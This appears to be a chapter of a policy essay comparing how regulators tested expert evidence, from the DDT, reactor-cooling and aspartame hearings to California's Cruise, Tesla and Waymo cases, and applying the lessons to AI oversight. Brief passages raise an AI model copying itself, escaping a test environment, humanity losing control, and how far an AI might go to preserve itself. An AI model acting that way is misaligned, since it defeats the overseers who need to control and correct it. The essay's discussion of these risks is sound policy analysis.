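The companies argued that Ruckelshaus should defer to Sweeney, who had watched the witnesses. Ruckelshaus replied that Sweeney had never said he disbelieved anyone because of how they testified, and the companies' lawyer conceded the point. The hearing was a useful test of some of the evidence. For example, the main witness against the claim that DDT thinned birds' eggshells was a graduate student with limited training in statistics, and Ruckelshaus gave the rebuttal no credit. But seven months of questioning could not settle how to extrapolate from mice to people, or which side should lose if the evidence was weak. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in December 1973.

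### Reactor cooling: doubts inside the agency

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the core can lose its cooling water, and heat from radioactivity can melt the fuel even after the chain reaction stops. An emergency system must flood the core again within about a minute. In small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970, the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe, a result the computer models had not predicted. The AEC still relied on such models in the interim safety criteria it issued in June 1971. Every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet those criteria.

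Members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the criteria in licensing hearings for individual reactors. To avoid repeating the argument at every plant, the AEC moved it to one national hearing. This was technically a rulemaking, but it had sworn witnesses and cross-examination. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The hearing's main phase ran from 27 January to 11 December 1972 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to *Nader v. Ray*, a judgment in a related lawsuit.

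The AEC refused to let the citizens' groups subpoena documents, but it released many internal memos after they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1970s account that favours the groups, quotes the transcript at length. In one of the released memos, written weeks before the criteria came out, two senior AEC safety specialists objected that the models could not predict the cooling system's performance well enough to license reactors.

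Myron Cherry, a lawyer for the groups, asked whether any member of the AEC team behind the criteria could not personally support its testimony. One of them, Norman Lauben, reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown if one variable in the models was 20 percent lower, a difference that others testified was within measurement error. The team's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed. Cherry asked which of the two understood that area better, and Hanauer said Lauben did.

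Other answers revealed how the AEC handled unwelcome research. A metallurgist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory named 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns. A manager from the Idaho test station testified that his reports on the failed tests had left out almost all discussion of what the results meant for real reactors. The AEC's head of reactor development, Milton Shaw, admitted that his office censored reports in the sense of keeping them factual and free of speculation. Shaw also insisted that the criteria were sound, but he couldn't name any document he had consulted for his testimony.

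Daniel Ford, an economist who had never studied physics at college, questioned him that day. The group's main technical witness, the physicist Henry Kendall, then withstood nearly two weeks of questioning, mostly from industry. Kendall readily agreed that the Oak Ridge scientists knew more about reactors than he did, but said the trouble was "that they are not heard."

Speaking up could put a person's job at risk. One of the two people who wrote the critical memo lost his post just before the hearing began, and the Idaho manager lost his after testifying, although the AEC denied that this was a reprisal. An AI agency that wanted candid answers from a developer's engineers would have to protect their jobs or question them about documents that already recorded their doubts.

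The hearing had a modest effect on the rule. In autumn 1972, while it was still going on, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the cooling issue and keep licensing 17 new plants. In December 1973 the AEC adopted final criteria close to those its staff had proposed. These lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel rods' metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and kept the other three interim criteria with some rewording. The hearing probably had more effect on the AEC itself. Shaw lost control of safety research in May 1973 and resigned weeks later, and in 1974 Congress voted to split the agency's promotional and regulatory work between separate bodies.

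In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit found the same transcript reassuring. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others had asked for 20 reactors to shut down or run at lower power. The court refused, partly because the vast majority of witnesses had thought the interim criteria safe enough to use for the time being. It also cited "unqualified support" from the AEC's outside advisory committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. But that committee had stayed away from the hearing. In a January 1972 letter, *ACRS PARTICIPATION IN RULE-MAKING HEARING* (1972), the committee said that the public should receive its advice only as written reports representing a consensus. Under cross-examination, Hanauer admitted that three of the members who knew most about emergency cooling had worries about the criteria. Those worries could exist alongside the committee's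 formal support, but they came out only through the questioning.

No witness could say whether the cooling would work in a full-sized reactor, because nobody had tested it in one. The AEC had planned larger tests, and the first with a nuclear core took place in December 1978. The fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. That result supported the AEC's view of its safety margins, though the test reactor was much smaller than a commercial one.

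### Aspartame: scientists as judges

The aspartame dispute went to scientists instead of a lawyer or agency employees. The FDA had approved the sweetener in 1974 based on studies from its maker, G.D. Searle. John Olney, a psychiatrist who studied brain damage in animals, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. They gave up their right to a formal hearing in return for a public board of inquiry, a panel of three independent scientists. The FDA had never used this kind of board before, and describes it as a forum without "the legal formalities of an evidentiary hearing".

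The board had to wait while investigators checked whether Searle's data were genuine. The FDA picked 15 of 144 studies for audit, examined three itself and gave 12 to a group of university pathologists. The audits took about two years and found no errors large enough to invalidate the studies. Checking raw records is slow work, and three days of testimony at a hearing can't replace it.

The three-day hearing took place in January and February 1980, with testimony mostly from Olney, Searle and the FDA's own food bureau. In October the board cleared aspartame of causing brain damage. It also found that Searle's rat studies had not ruled out brain tumours, and withdrew approval pending further animal tests. In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, accepted the board's conclusion about brain damage but reversed its conclusion about tumours.

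The FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) shows how much depended on the share of these rats that develop brain tumours without eating aspartame. The board relied on published studies that put it below 1 percent. But about 2 percent of Searle's untreated rats had tumours (7 of 356), so the board doubted that Searle's studies could prove anything about safety. Hayes preferred National Cancer Institute data on the same strain from the same supplier, in which 8 of 368 untreated rats (2.2 percent) had tumours. If that was the normal rate, Searle's untreated rats were a fair comparison group.

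Hayes then compared the treated rats with the untreated ones. Everyone agreed that one study showed no effect. In another, the board had seen signs that tumours increased with the dose and appeared earlier. Hayes thought the first sign depended largely on one unusual tumour and the second partly on factual errors. He also drew support from a Japanese rat study that arrived after the board had decided. The participants had no chance to criticise that study, which is a weakness in a decision that overruled the people who had heard the evidence.

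The law required Searle to show a "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless. Hayes's advisers disagreed about whether it had, and UPI (1987) reported that three statisticians on the six-member team thought it had not. Later evidence has mostly supported Hayes's decision. The FDA has reviewed more than 100 studies and still considers aspartame safe for the general population, though IARC classified it as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2023 on limited evidence. These later findings can't show whether the evidence in 1981 was good enough.

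| | DDT | Reactor cooling | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Seven months | Over ten months for the main phase | Three days |
| Who presided | One examiner | Three AEC employees | Three university scientists |
| Main witnesses | 125, including cancer researchers and wildlife biologists | Government, industry and citizens' group experts | Olney, Searle and the FDA's food bureau |
| Advice to the agency's head | Keep essential uses | Staff proposed slightly stricter criteria | Require more animal tests |
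| Final decision | Ban on most crop uses | Much as staff proposed | Approval |

### The science court

The aspartame board resembled an idea that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had been promoting since 1967. Kantrowitz, who ran a research laboratory for the Avco company, wanted a separate institution to settle the scientific facts in public disputes. A presidential advisory group that he led worked out the details in 1976, and the press called the proposed institution a *science court*.

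Each side would choose a scientist to argue its case before a panel of scientific judges. The judges would come from neighbouring fields, so they could follow the argument without having a position to defend. Each advocate would first submit a list of factual claims, and the other would accept or challenge each one. A mediator would try to resolve the challenged claims. The advocates would then cross-examine each other about the claims still in dispute, and the judges would publish a statement of what was known and how certain it was. The judges would not recommend policy, which Kantrowitz thought elected officials should decide.

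For AI, the list of claims might include "the model can copy itself to another computer without help" but not "the agency should ban the model". Much of the value would come before any hearing, because two opponents who had to mark each other's claims as true or false would probably find that they disagreed about fewer of them than the public thought.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. Whoever drafts the questions decides what the dispute is about. A court that asked only whether a model had ever escaped its test environment would not consider whether the developer should have run the test. Others thought that advocates would exaggerate differences that scientists normally work out among themselves, or that the public would treat a majority verdict as settled and ignore a minority that later proved right. There was also no obvious way to find neutral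 judges, especially in a small field.

The aspartame case weakens one reply that Kantrowitz's supporters could make, which is that agencies already face these problems and usually hide them. The board's members were respected scientists with a narrow question, yet they disagreed with the FDA's scientists about which rats made a fair comparison. They also had to decide how much doubt was acceptable, the kind of policy judgement that a science court was supposed to avoid.

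In September 1976 the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the American Association for the Advancement of Science sponsored a meeting on the proposal. Soon afterwards Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line. The two sides could not agree on terms. The farmers wanted to debate whether the line should cross their land at all, not just its effects on health. The hearing never took place, and no government has set up a permanent science court.

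### Two limits from the Supreme Court

In the 1970s, some judges tried to make agencies use more cross-examination. Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit wrote in 1973 that a good framework for decisions would ideally include a clash between opposing experts and some right to question them (Environmental Law Reporter 1973). Three years later, his court rejected part of an Atomic Energy Commission rule about the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. The commission had allowed written comments and oral statements but no cross-examination, even though its conclusions about radioactive waste rested heavily on one official's short statement. In the court's view, this procedure had unfairly limited the opponents' ability to air the issues (Environmental Law Reporter 1976).

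The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that courts generally cannot force an agency to add procedures that neither Congress nor the Constitution requires. Otherwise, agencies could not predict what a court would demand and would hold a full trial over every rule to be safe. An agency may still choose to allow cross-examination, as the AEC had in the reactor-cooling hearing. Anyone who wants to question a developer's experts before a federal AI rule is issued therefore has to persuade Congress or the agency to allow it. Courts can still check whether the evidence supports a rule.

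*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits the penalties an agency can impose after a hearing before its own judges. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. An administrative law judge found against him, and the agency imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury, because the penalty was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled fraud, which courts had traditionally tried. The dissenting justices warned that more than 200 statutes let agencies impose such penalties.

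The ruling left in place a 1977 decision that allowed OSHA to fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules. A federal AI agency might therefore be able to fine a developer for skipping a required test, but would probably have to go to court to punish one for lying to customers about the results. A jury would then hear the technical evidence. *Jarkesy* concerned penalties, so it doesn't directly prevent an agency's judge from deciding whether a model should get a licence. States can also use their own procedures, because the constitutional right to a jury in civil cases binds only the federal government.

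### Fines in the EU without a trial

The European Commission can fine an AI developer without calling a witness. The regulation that governs the Commission's access to models also gives the developer a right to be heard in writing. The Commission opens proceedings, investigates, and sends the developer preliminary findings that explain what it thinks the developer did wrong. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, or about 35,000 words, and can attach evidence that doesn't count towards the limit.

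Once it has the preliminary findings, the company can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company names can normally see the rest of the evidence in full, but they may not pass it on to the company. They can therefore check a rival's evidence without revealing the rival's secrets to the company's engineers. But the engineers, who know the model best, may be unable to explain a mistake in evidence they cannot see.

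The rules exclude the internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel from this right. If an AI Office staff member had written a memo doubting the case, the company would have no right to read it or question its author. In the reactor hearing, memos of that kind did the most to expose the weakness of the official position.

The Commission both investigates and decides cases, and its AI rules do not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in EU competition cases. Outsiders have even less of a role. The Environmental Defense Fund was a party to the DDT hearing, with its own lawyers and witnesses, but campaign groups have no similar right under the AI rules. The main exception is that a business that builds on the developer's model can give its views before the Commission closes the proceedings, if its complaint started the case.

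The European procedure should be faster than an American trial, and the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. In an urgent case involving a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on an initial finding that the company broke the law. It generally has five years from the offence to impose a fine, though steps in the investigation restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The company can test the case most fully afterwards, before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

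### Hearings before legislators

Legislators hold hearings to decide what laws to pass and to put pressure on companies, so they don't have to make findings about anyone. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned AI companies and their critics at a hearing of the full council, which CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* (2026) called rare. The council also had several legislative proposals to review.

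*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, said he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified that their systems were already improving people's lives and they were intensely focused on safety.

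An administrative law judge would want to separate what Coxon saw from what he predicts. Documents and other witnesses could confirm or contradict what he saw, as with any whistleblower's account. Questioning could bring out the reasons for his estimate of the chance of losing control, but could not confirm the number, because it is a forecast. The companies' assurances would need just as much checking.

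The council's questions had a different purpose. Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most strongly, and why. According to the New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026), the question implied that lawmakers should aim for that guardrail. Asking this is a sensible way to learn about a company's interests, but the answer wouldn't prove that the guardrail works. Williams also cited his conversation with Anthropic's model Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself. In a formal hearing, Anthropic could have asked for the whole conversation and the model version, since a chatbot's answer can depend heavily on how someone asks.

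Legislators can quickly hear from people whom a formal case would exclude. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. However, SpaceXAI responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone.

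## Cruise, Tesla and Waymo before California regulators

California's regulators have repeatedly had to judge AI companies' own accounts of how safe their driving software is. Two state agencies share this work. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers and issues permits for driverless vehicles. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in them.

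### Cruise: the missing twenty feet

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, expand its driverless taxi service. According to the commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), Cruise had met the requirements. Opponents complained that the requirements were too weak, since driverless cars had got in the way of emergency crews more than 50 times.

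Less than two months later, on the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), the order that opened the commission's case, sets out what Cruise told officials and when:

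| Date (October 2023) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | A Cruise employee tells a CPUC analyst by phone that the car stopped immediately, and leaves out the dragging |
| 5 | CPUC investigators ask Cruise for information, including video |
| 11 | CPUC staff learn that the DMV is trying to get a longer video of the crash |
| 19 | Cruise sends the CPUC the full video |
| 24 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permit for driverless testing |

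The DMV suspended the permit under a regulation on acts or omissions that make a company's testing "an unreasonable risk to the public". It counted Cruise's failure to disclose everything as such an omission. That is reasonable, because an agency that is told only part of what a car did can't tell whether the car should be on the road. The suspension also automatically stopped Cruise from carrying passengers without a driver.

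On the same day, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, "including the full video". The CPUC had the full video by then, but the investigator who had requested it said in a sworn declaration to the CPUC that Cruise had never offered the footage before answering the request.

The CPUC's 1 December order required Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised. The commission did not have to prove intent to deceive, since leaving out essential facts could be enough to break its rules. The case was therefore limited to matters that phone notes and emails could establish, such as what the employee said and when the video arrived.

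Cruise was due to answer questions under oath at an evidentiary hearing in February 2024. In January it offered to pay $75,000 and report more data about collisions and blocked traffic lanes, and asked for mediation. In CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), Judge Robert Mason refused mediation because Cruise was the only party to the case and would be "negotiating against and with itself". He asked why Cruise should not pay at least $112,500, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days before it gave a full account.

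But Mason also postponed the evidentiary hearing and scheduled a hearing on the settlement instead. Cruise was paying an outside law firm to investigate the company's dealings with regulators, and Mason told Cruise to bring someone who could answer questions about that investigation. He and the commissioners could question that person, but there was no opposing party to do so.

Cruise later raised its offer to $112,500, and the CPUC approved the settlement in June 2024. San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation. The commission declined and relied on the law firm's report, according to SFist (2024). Mason argued that a settlement would free staff to oversee Cruise instead of spending time on "potentially protracted litigation". That is a fair point about a small penalty, but the decision left a company-funded report as the main account of the company's conduct.

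Claims Journal's *GM’s Self-Driving Cruise Unit To Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report* (2024) described the penalty as the maximum, which it was under the provision Mason had used for his calculation. The commission's 2023 order had also cited a provision allowing up to $100,000 per offence, and another that counts each day as a separate offence. If those applied, 15 days could have cost Cruise $1.5 million.

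NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise's passenger permit remained suspended after the settlement, with no date set for reinstatement. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, so neither agency had to decide whether the cars had become safe enough to carry passengers in California again.

### Tesla: what the names led people to believe

Tesla's driver-assistance software can steer and brake, but a person has to supervise it constantly. From May 2021, Tesla's website called versions of it "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The site also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then or when the case ended, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

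The DMV began investigating Tesla in 2021 and in 2022 accused it of misleading consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), though the DMV's own announcements date the accusations to November 2023. The DMV wanted to suspend or revoke Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California, so the case went to Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge in a separate state office. Tesla asked her to dismiss the case in June 2024. She refused because Tesla had not shown that the DMV would have no relevant evidence to present at a hearing (Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024)).

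At the five-day hearing in July 2025, Tesla argued that it had "clearly and consistently" told drivers to supervise the software. It also said that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future updates, and that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. The last two arguments are hard to reconcile, since a promise about future updates makes sense only if buyers take the phrase literally.

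Cox looked at the advertising and at surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, an account openly critical of Tesla, describes her reasoning. She found "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla could not defend the sentence about the driver's seat as a description of its plans, because it was in the present tense. Tesla had long compared "Autopilot" to the autopilot in a plane, which still needs a pilot, and Cox accepted that the word was not plainly false. But she found it misleading, because a reasonable person could think that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention.

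Surveys are good evidence on that point because they can show how people understand a phrase before anyone gets hurt relying on it. But the answers depend on what respondents saw. If they saw only the name, Tesla could object that real buyers also see warnings. A survey also can't show how owners drive after months with the software, and the DMV had alleged that overconfidence contributed to dozens of crashes and several deaths.

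Cox did not need to settle that allegation. *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* reports that she held the DMV can act against deceptive advertising without evidence that it "actually has deceived or harmed any person". Tesla later complained that no customer had come forward, but Cox's reading of the law did not require one to. When considering remedies, however, she ruled out repaying customers, partly because nobody had put a figure on their losses.

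In November 2025 Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. Tesla called the suspension "draconian", but Cox thought Tesla had given no reason to expect a name change without it. On 16 December the DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalty, permanently shelving the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

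On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla would keep its licences because it had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla had meanwhile asked a court to overturn the DMV's decision, arguing in a complaint dated 13 February that the DMV had never proved that consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. No ruling had been reported by early December. If Tesla wins on this point, the DMV may need much stronger evidence of what buyers believed before it can bring a similar case.

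Tesla's customers have had more trouble than the DMV in challenging the company's self-driving claims. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that let California buyers sue as a group over those claims, because they had not proved that they all saw the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. The ruling was about whether they could sue together, so it doesn't contradict Cox's finding that the names were misleading. It shows why a regulator may be better placed than customers to challenge a claim made to millions of people, since the DMV did not have to trace who had read what.

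### Waymo's 82 percent

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In September 2026 it announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82 percent reduction (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). By those figures, its cars had about 185 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,025.

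Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The company compares their crash rate with the average human rate over the same distance in the areas where it operates, and counts crashes no matter who caused them. Matching the areas is important because driving in central San Francisco is different from driving in rural Nevada. Including all crashes avoids arguments about blame, in which Waymo would often have the only detailed recording.

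The analysis excludes miles with a human at the wheel. It covers only five areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), so it includes nothing from newer markets such as Miami. The 82 percent figure covers only crashes that injured someone, so it doesn't count a car that drives into a building site without injuring anyone.

Outside researchers have partly confirmed the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). IIHS counted crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police, not just those with injuries, so its figure may differ from Waymo's.

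The results varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). In Austin it was higher than the human rate (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Waymo did not open its Austin service to the public until 2025, so the sample there was probably small.

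Even this study depended on Waymo for mileage data, because federal rules make companies report crashes but not how far their cars drive, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without the distance. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the researchers threw out roughly a quarter of the crash reports because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or weren't really crashes. A regulator that relied on the raw counts would have overestimated the cars' crash rate.

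Critics also object that robotaxis are empty part of the time, and an empty car has no passengers to injure. Waymo replies that this is unlikely to explain so large a reduction, since an empty car can still injure people outside it. Critics also complain that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. That matters little for injury crashes, because human drivers would have had about 1,000 of them over the distance Waymo has driven, but it matters more for deaths, which are much rarer.

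The objection to the benchmark is harder to dismiss. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher benchmark, and a regulator might reasonably expect a commercial service to beat it. Fitzgerald (2026) thinks human drivers are far too low a bar and would rather put the money into public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. That is an argument about transport policy and doesn't show that Waymo's figures are wrong.

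### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another Waymo car appeared to try to drive around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways for both testing and paid rides.

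The earlier incidents were crucial to the DMV's judgment that Waymo's operations were hazardous. Waymo cars entered active construction zones on 18 May, and the DMV then imposed restrictions and Waymo took corrective action. In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over a software fault that could make them enter a closed construction zone and keep going (Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026)). In November Waymo cars entered construction zones again. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying the operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment present.

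Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, though its cars still run on city streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 areas. The California ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. No report had appeared by early December that the DMV had lifted the ban.

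A good average can easily hide a bad result on one kind of road. Suppose a robotaxi company drives 95 million miles on city streets and 5 million on freeways, with these invented results:

| | City streets | Freeways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes expected from human drivers | 380 | 5 | 385 |
| Robotaxi injury crashes | 57 | 10 | 67 |
| Difference | 85% fewer | Twice as many | 83% fewer |

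A company could truthfully advertise 83 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers even if its cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers on freeways. Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars have this problem, but if they did, the overall figure would barely show it.

Software also fails differently from people, because every car running it may make the same mistake. If one car misreads the cones at a road closure, others in the fleet may misread them too, so the danger can grow quickly with the size of the fleet. The danger may also appear before anyone is injured, and in that case the DMV would be wrong to wait for the crash statistics to get worse.

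The DMV's decision is also open to criticism, because the agency did not establish how often human drivers enter closures or whether Waymo's cars are otherwise safer than people on freeways. If they are, some passengers may now make the same trips with less safe drivers. Still, the DMV had good evidence that the earlier fix had failed, and it left Waymo free to operate on city streets, where the company has driven most of its miles.

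### What each procedure settled

| | Cruise | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Phone call, requests and video | Advertising and consumer surveys | Reports of cars entering closures |
| Established | Cruise gave an incomplete account for 15 days | The names were misleading | The problem came back after a fix |
| Time taken | 22 days from crash to suspension, over eight months to penalty | More than four years from investigation to decision | Six days from the Route 101 incident to the ban |
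| Not decided | Whether the cars were safe enough to return | Whether the names caused crashes | How safe the cars are on freeways compared with people |

The DMV acted quickly against Cruise and Waymo because it only had to establish what happened in a few recent events and could restore a permit later. The Tesla case took far longer, even though the central evidence had been on a public website from the start.

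None of these cases produced a ruling on how safe driving software has to be. For Waymo, at least, a regulator could set such a standard and check it, because there are crash counts, mileage and a human benchmark. New California rules from April 2026 are a partial step towards this, since they require companies to report more data and make the safety criteria for permits stricter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

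## What tests can show about a disaster that has not happened

Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because both have had enough crashes to count. No such count exists for an AI system that might help someone shut down a power grid. A regulator can still learn from a long period without a disaster, and can work out how much with a short calculation.

### How much a clean record proves

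Suppose every trial of a system, such as a mile driven or a year of operation, carries the same small probability *p* of disaster, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials safely is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible value of *p*, statisticians usually ask when this chance would fall to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

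*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the *rule of three*, if 1,000 trials pass without a disaster, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3 in 1,000. The true probability may be far lower, or zero.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They got this figure by dividing 3 by the 2013 death rate in the United States, which was 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short even with no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

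To show that a frontier model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 model-years without one. With 20 models in use at any time, that would take 1,500 years. Ten years without a catastrophe would only show that the risk was below about 1.5 percent per model per year.

Even that assumes the trials are independent, but copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, like the cars in a robotaxi fleet. If 1,000 independent copies ran for a year without an incident, the upper limit on the probability of failure would be 0.3 percent per copy. If the copies had identical weaknesses and met identical conditions, they would amount to a single trial, and the upper limit would be 95 percent. The real limit is somewhere between the two, and nobody knows where. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the one situation in which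 a model fails and then tell each other about it. When a developer releases a new version, much of the old record no longer applies.

### Weinberg's trans-science

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed the name *trans-science* for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. Many are questions of fact. One of his examples was whether a radiation dose of 150 millirem would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, as experiments with larger doses suggested. Checking this directly, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, would take about 8 billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Measuring it directly, he wrote, might require building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

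Weinberg thought that a scientist's first duty in such a dispute was to make clear where the science ended. That boundary can move, because a better instrument or a cheaper experiment may make a question answerable. For AI, testers can settle in days the scientific question of whether a model can break into a copy of a utility's network. The likelihood that someone will use the model to black out a region within five years is a trans-scientific question, at least for now.

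Regulators can't refuse to answer questions of the second kind, because doing nothing also depends on an answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harms, and gives the immaturity of AI evaluation as one reason. This broad view is sensible, but a simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions, as nuclear regulators found in the 1970s.

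### Calculating reactor accidents from their parts

In 1972, the year of its hearing on emergency cooling, the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of accident risks. No large commercial reactor had melted down, so his team could not estimate the risk from past meltdowns. But pumps, valves and pipes failed regularly, and industry had records of how often.

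The team drew *event trees*, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system then works. To estimate how often a system would fail, they drew *fault trees*, which trace its failure back to the parts that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that accident. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment building fails one time in ten, so all three happen together once in a million years.

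That multiplication assumes the failures are independent. If the cooling and the containment equipment share a power supply, and the cooling usually fails because that supply is lost, the containment will usually fail too. The accident then becomes almost ten times as likely, although none of the three original numbers has changed.

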